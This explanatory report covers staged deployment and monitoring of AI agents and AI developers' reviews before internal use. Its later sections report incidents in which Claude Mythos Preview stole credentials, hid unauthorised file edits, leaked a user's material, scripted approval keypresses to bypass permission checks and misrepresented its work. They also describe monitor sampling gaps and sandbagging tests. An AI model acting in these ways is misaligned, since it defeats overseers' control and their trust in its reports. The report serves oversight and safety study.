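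Even a carefully tested average can hide a problem. At Netflix, a new version can have the same average delay before a video starts as the old one but more very long waits, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of values. Similarly, the shop's total payout does not change if the refund agent wrongly refuses five $40 refunds and wrongly pays one of $200.

If an agent makes one of the most serious errors, such as paying for the same order twice, the shop can stop it without a statistical test.

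### What to monitor

The shop has to watch what the agent does as well as what it tells customers, because an agent can write a well-worded email about a refund it sent to the wrong card. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and reasoning that departs from the expected pattern. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the logs. For the refund agent, one program could compare every "your refund is on its way" email with the payment service's records.

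Other signs come from people:

- **Sampled review:** A clerk examines 20 randomly chosen decisions a day, which takes an hour at three minutes each. Over a week, 140 decisions without a serious error would rule out only rates above about 2%, so the clerk should also check every unusually large refund.
- **Overrides:** The shop records each time a clerk reverses the agent's decision, and why. A rising rate may mean that the agent has become worse or that the policy has changed.
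- **Complaints:** Staff link each complaint to the log of that request. Huo and colleagues suggest ranking such reports by frequency and business impact.

The shop should also look for drift, a gradual change in the requests or in the agent's behaviour. In the survey by Qi and colleagues, a change in the pattern of tool calls triggers a new round of tests. If the refund agent checks the delivery record in 98% of cases and the figure falls to 85%, the shop should find out why before errors lead to complaints, even if the refunds still look reasonable.

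Because the logs hold customers' personal data, Qi and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and limiting who can read them.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback does not bring back money or emails that the agent has already sent. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), engineers can always restore the agent's own information by cutting its record back to an earlier point, but they may be able to reverse only part of what it has changed in the outside world.

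A compensating step is a new action that repairs an earlier one as far as possible. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s, where the saga pattern divides a long job into small steps and gives each one a matching step that undoes it. Suppose the refund agent marks a lamp as returned, pays the customer and sends an email. If the shop finds that the lamp never came back, it recovers the payment and then corrects the return record. Restoring last night's copy of the database instead would erase every order placed since.

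*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether compensation is possible, and requires explicit authorisation for those that nobody can reverse. For the refund agent, the list might be:

| Action | Can the shop reverse it? | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a note on a case | Yes | Restore the old note |
| Scheduling a refund for later that day | Yes | Cancel it before the money leaves |
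| Paying a refund | Partly | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Refusing a fair claim | Partly | Pay the refund and apologise |
| Sending an email | No | Send a correction |
| Sending a customer's details to a stranger | No | Warn the customer, and report the leak where the law requires it |

Delaying a dangerous action can make it safer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests telling users about medium-risk actions and giving them perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. The shop could hold every refund for an hour so that the owner could cancel a whole batch after an alert. Customers would hardly notice the delay.

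Compensation can fail too, because a customer may have spent the money. Restarting an agent can cause new damage if it repeats old actions instead of repairing them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, warns about such duplicate actions and recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If the refund agent relied on a faulty delivery file, staff could then find every refund based on that file. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism. That figure covers research rather than companies' systems, but it suggests that the shop will have to design much of its own recovery procedure.

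### Changes that send the agent back

Even a committed agent may have to return to an earlier stage. The right stage depends on which of the earlier evidence still applies:

| Change | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|
| A new model, or signs that the supplier has changed the current one | Sandbox tests and replay, then a shadow run |
| A new tool or a higher payment limit | Sandbox tests of the new power, then a shadow run |
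| A new kind of request, such as orders from another country | A shadow run on those requests |
| Removing a clerk's approval | Independent review, then a small live release |
| More traffic of the same kind | The gate for the next increase |
| A serious error | A stop, then the sandbox with the corrected version |

A silent model update is the hardest of these to notice, because nobody at the shop has changed anything. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that suppliers can change a model's weights, safety rules or supporting software while customers keep using the same address. It cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 with no change of version. The test ran the code exactly as the model delivered it, so a change in formatting alone could lower the score, but such a change would also have broken an automated system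 that runs the code.

*AI Assurance* (2026) gives an invented example of a subtler change. A travel assistant has instructions to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet update, it sometimes ignores them. No error message appears, so the company notices only when customer satisfaction falls weeks later.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes in 189 model services from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token (a word or part of one) from each service and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. These probabilities can shift even when the visible answer stays the same. The researchers detected 37 changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which customers might expect to be stable. They had no independent record of what had really changed, and the method does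 not show whether a model became better or worse. But the results do show that an unchanged name is weak evidence that the model is unchanged. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model in a company's compliance documents may therefore differ from the one its customers are using.

The refund shop can run the same 50 test requests every night and check whether the results fall within their usual range. If the agent normally passes 48 and one night passes 38, the owner should act without waiting for the supplier to confirm a change. Restoring the agent's old instructions would not help, because the old model may no longer exist. The shop would have to return the requests to the clerks, switch to another model it has already tested, or have a clerk approve each refund while the builders investigate.

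### Approval of each action as a stage

Having a person approve each action is a natural step between the shadow run and letting the agent act independently. For example, the agent drafts a refund, and the shop sends the money only if a clerk approves it. At one minute per request, reviewing 100 requests a day takes under two hours. Reviewing 2,000 would take more than 33 hours a day, so the shop would need at least four clerks who did nothing else.

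The larger problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command.

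The testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Early in a session they stopped about 17%, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. An automatic check that uses a model to examine each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also added little to the automatic check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the automatic check alone. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

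People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve or reject every action still allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

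Another group in the study could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had to decide on each action individually. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, since nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Others were more worrying, such as letting it read private messages.

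Clearer approval prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the action would do. A refund clerk should therefore see "Pay $180 for a parcel still in transit" rather than just an order number and a button.

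A long series of approvals may also mean that the clerk has stopped checking carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Before relaxing the approval step, the shop should add some deliberately wrong drafts, which the payment service will refuse even if the clerk approves them, and count how many the clerk catches. It can then keep approval for the few large or unusual refunds and let software check the rest.

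### How fast to widen a release

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand) recommend deploying agents in phases, gradually increasing their access and autonomy. They also recommend evaluating agents continuously to decide when to expand their work or take access away. System designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, software should restrict its permissions automatically.

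The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. The refund shop, for example, might find that a simple rule could settle every claim under $10.

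This advice is hard to apply because the agencies give no threshold for low risk. A refund agent reads customers' personal data and moves money, so a strict reader would let it prepare refunds but not pay them. A less strict reader might allow small refunds with a firm daily limit. The guidance also sets no minimum length or size for a phase, so a company could follow it and still miss most rare faults by running a release for only two days.

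There is a reasonable case for releasing agents sooner, because a company that spends a year testing a defensive agent may face attackers who use AI the whole time. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (*AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, Computer Weekly, 2026). They also urged companies to adopt AI (Berger, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, 2026).

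Slow releases also have ordinary drawbacks. Anthropic reports that business users who let its automatic check replace manual approval complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Keen users may be more likely to choose that mode, so the check may not have caused the whole difference. Suppose the refund shop's agent would make 20 fewer mistakes a day than the clerks at full traffic, as in the earlier shadow run. Keeping it at 5% of traffic for 30 days would then mean about 570 mistakes that the agent could have prevented.

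Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes could do. If the agent's worst error is a $40 refund that the shop can easily absorb, waiting a month to rule out rare faults probably does more harm than good. If a rare error could expose thousands of customers' records, it is reasonable to accept 570 small mistakes while gathering more evidence. The shop can also quickly give the agent more of the small refunds while clerks continue to approve the large ones.

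## How AI developers review a model before their own staff use it

The refund shop buys its model from an outside developer, whose own staff may have spent weeks before the sale using it as an agent to write code, run experiments and manage servers. This work affects live systems, so internal use counts as production even though no customer is involved.

By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service at Anthropic. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers would have rejected the idea of giving it that much access a year earlier.

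A review tied to public release comes too late to control the risks of internal use. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the model's system card and offered it to selected partners. Such a review would also miss any model that is never released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and does not plan to release it.

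An agent inside an AI company can also do kinds of damage that a refund agent cannot. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes eight ways Anthropic thinks a misaligned model, one that acts on aims its developers would reject, could cause a catastrophe. Several depend on inside access. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide a backdoor in the company's code, or plant data that shapes later models. A fault planted in a future model could reach every customer who uses it, whereas a wrong refund costs the shop at most $200.

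### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as the capability and safety tests run during training looked satisfactory. It deployed early versions immediately in tools such as Claude Code, where they could take many actions without human approval. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw such a large rise in capability that it added a 24-hour review before the model could work as an agent inside the company. It wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its systems.

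For those 24 hours, engineers kept the first usable version out of the agentic tools and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal activity) ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| An automated investigator tries many invented situations, including on a version with its awareness of being tested suppressed | Misbehaviour, and whether the model behaves better when it recognises a test |
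| Tests of the skills needed to evade safeguards | Whether the model could finish a secret task without a monitor noticing |
| Checks for sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose | Whether its scores for dangerous capabilities are too low |
| Measurements of how much it can work out without writing anything down | How much planning people would miss by reading its written reasoning |
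| Replay of a week of real prompts from the staff's coding agents | How it handles the company's ordinary work |
| A review of its recent behaviour in training | Bad habits it has already shown |
| Attacks by security specialists | Whether it would steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's main cryptographic keys |

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test, it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

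The model was considerably better than its predecessor at completing secret tasks unnoticed, and it could reason further without writing anything down, which makes hidden planning more plausible. It also tended to misrepresent its work, for example by inventing steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitting incorrect mathematical proofs. Anthropic judged that such behaviour was still detectable, though the model's competence made it harder to spot.

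The team put its findings into a single recommendation, and the model had no agentic access until research leaders had reviewed it and made a decision. This made the review a real gate, but it was a weaker example of independent review. The testers came from several specialities, which helps reduce blind spots, but they all worked for the developer, and research leaders have an obvious interest in getting a better model for their own teams.

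### What appeared only in later use

The most concerning behaviour got past the review. It emerged only afterwards, when staff were using the model for real work and software was monitoring the results. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. Examples from internal use and testing include:

- The model searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that staff had deliberately not given it, including some for messaging services and source code.
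- It found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept those edits out of the record of changes.
- It posted an internal user's technical material on a public web page, against the user's wishes.
- After software stopped it from starting a second agent with permission checks switched off, it started one with the checks on and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever a prompt appeared.

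Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. This distinction matters for predicting what a model will do next, but a stolen credential can cause harm whatever the motive. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to the misbehavior, and it has not seen the final version misbehave as severely.

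In a later retrospective, the company gave several reasons why the review had missed these problems. Sandbox tests cannot easily imitate very long sessions or reveal rare behaviour. The test group was too small to produce the variety of work that the whole staff would, and the team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

A developer that tests a model with a few people for one day will probably miss rare faults. Suppose, as an invented example, that a serious fault appears in one of every 100,000 working sessions. If 20 testers each run 20 sessions in a day, they have a 0.4% chance of seeing it. If 1,000 employees each run 20 sessions a day for 14 days, they produce 280,000 sessions and have a 94% chance.

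The second group can find the fault only by running into it on real systems. A developer can limit the damage by widening internal use in steps, as the refund shop does with its customers. For example, 50 employees could use the model for three days with credentials that don't allow deleting other people's work or reaching the training systems. The developer could then add more people, and grant those permissions last.

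Anthropic still considered the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier version, so that technical problems would not use up the 24 hours, and to run more of them inside the tools its staff use. The review has since become part of the company's regular reporting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the process before internal deployment.

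### Unmonitored agents and other disclosures

The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating was still "very low" in June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model.

A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the higher rating mainly to an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but raised it as a precaution.

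One company disclosed that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging this employee's use of AI, and the automated monitoring did not cover it. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and the monitoring didn't cover those agents either. The company learned what was happening only after one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

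Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Deleted jobs are easy to notice, but if the agent had copied sensitive files instead, Anthropic might never have found out. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

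A reviewer who treated the instructions as part of the release candidate might have caught the old ones before a more capable model received them. Making logging a condition of access is better protection, because if the cluster blocks any agent whose session isn't recorded, an employee can't create an unmonitored agent by accident.

Even where monitoring exists, it often examines only a sample. The blog post lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitoring models read after the fact. The last column below adds a calculation of how many times something would have to happen before a monitor had a 95% chance of reading at least one case:

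| Internal traffic | Share examined | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent tools | All | 1 |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

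The calculation assumes random, independent sampling. A long incident usually contains many tool calls, so the true chance of catching it is higher than the table shows. But a monitor can miss a bad case it reviews, especially in the first and third rows, where it receives the model's output but not the request that led to it. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

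The low sampling rates have mattered. According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher rating all came from the kind of traffic the monitors sampled at 0.2%. Similarly, thezvi points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed this only during a large retrospective review begun after OpenAI's July incident.

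A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, workers employed by outside firms to rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had this access, which covered some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A developer can detect this kind of failure within a day by regularly sending a harmless test message that should trigger an alert.

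### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time.

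The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes stopping AI development but argues that companies need to slow down enough to steer it safely. It also calls for a law requiring a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The 24-hour review kept a model out of agentic tools altogether, whereas the new 14-day wait restricts only one purpose, so staff could still use the model for safety research or customer support during that time. The wait also ends on a set date, without the decision that concluded the review. A developer could combine the two by collecting monitored sessions during the 14 days and then requiring a second decision before the model works on its successors.

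This would work only if someone examined enough sessions. In the earlier example, 1,000 employees had a 94% chance of encountering a one-in-100,000 fault in 14 days. If monitors read only a quarter of those employees' sessions, their chance of catching the fault falls to about 50%, and if they read 0.2%, it falls to less than 1%.

The rule's wording also leaves some cases unclear. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still adjusting its training, so a period that starts "after training" may begin when the model has already been in use for weeks. It is also hard to say what counts as capabilities research. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Better filtering can produce a better model, so the company needs to decide whether that work has to wait.

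Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the wait but wants it to be longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

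*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same model of AI progress.

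The most critical response was *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström thinks AI companies should stop rather than slow down, and calls the offer inadequate. Häggström supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away. Six waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

Keeping a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days has some value as a trial, though the critics are right that it will not gain the year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland considers the delay "non-negligible" and sees a benefit in practising the technique. If the company can't manage a two-week delay, it will learn this before it needs a longer one.

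### Company rules and state laws

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have written rules that cover internal use, but these depend more on capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for testing any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use. Models that reach the framework's "High" level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those that reach "Critical" need them even during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

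The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before the company externally releases a model that reaches certain capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment.

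A threshold saves effort on models that pose little danger, but it can miss problems like the one Anthropic found, where early versions of Mythos Preview stole credentials and leaked files while doing ordinary programming. Since harm depends on access as well as capability, even a model below every threshold needs a check before it gets powerful credentials. OpenAI's newer rules on stopping and restarting tests, which followed its July incident, address part of this risk.

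California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in explicitly covering internal use. Its fullest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

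The law does not require the state's approval before staff start using a model. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. Highly capable models can also fall below the law's computing threshold, because better training methods can produce them with fewer operations.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act's main duties are due to begin in January 2027.

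Both laws therefore rely on disclosure. Amodei's proposals go further by requiring developers to complete a risk assessment each time they begin using a new frontier model internally, and by letting the government block that use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

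### What outside reviewers can see and say

Without such a law, outsiders review internal use on terms the developer agrees to. The most active reviewer is METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Its reviews of Anthropic show how much those terms can vary.

The first review was a pilot and covered a 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version because it could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets. METR saw all of the removed text, and Anthropic asked it whether the removals were appropriate. This protects readers from a developer that hides weak parts of its argument by claiming secrecy.

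In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and largely agreed with the company's conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, one about the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended that people read the first.

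METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report in response to that review, but METR had no power over internal use. The February report concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and by the time the review appeared, Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for more than two months. Unlike a reviewer of the refund agent, who can refuse a promotion, METR could only say that the argument for an earlier model was inadequate.

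In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report with less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

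If a developer can veto publication, even the reviews it allows are less credible, because readers cannot know whether it has blocked others. Anthropic's record is encouraging, since METR's critical review did appear. A better contract would let the developer remove specific secrets but not stop publication, and would let the reviewer say publicly when it disagrees with a removal.

A reviewer who only reads a company's report can spot a bad argument but can't easily detect a false statement or a missing incident. Testing the systems directly is more informative. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to the blog post on the August report. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

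METR also ran a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 of the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model. This suits internal use well because the danger depends on a company's permissions and monitoring, which stay in place when one model replaces another.

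Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. In principle, such an evaluator could have questioned the lack of logging for some staff's agents before one of those agents deleted anything. Amodei wants the law to require this arrangement at all frontier AI companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can already request an external review of a Risk Report and could do so more often. thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

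Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

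The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A company has good reason to protect sensitive information, even from an evaluator it trusts, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. But staff who are unsure what they may share will probably share less, even if the company did not intend this. Developers can reduce that uncertainty by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on a written list of what it may see, giving staff that list, and having someone outside the research teams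 answer questions about unclear cases within a day.
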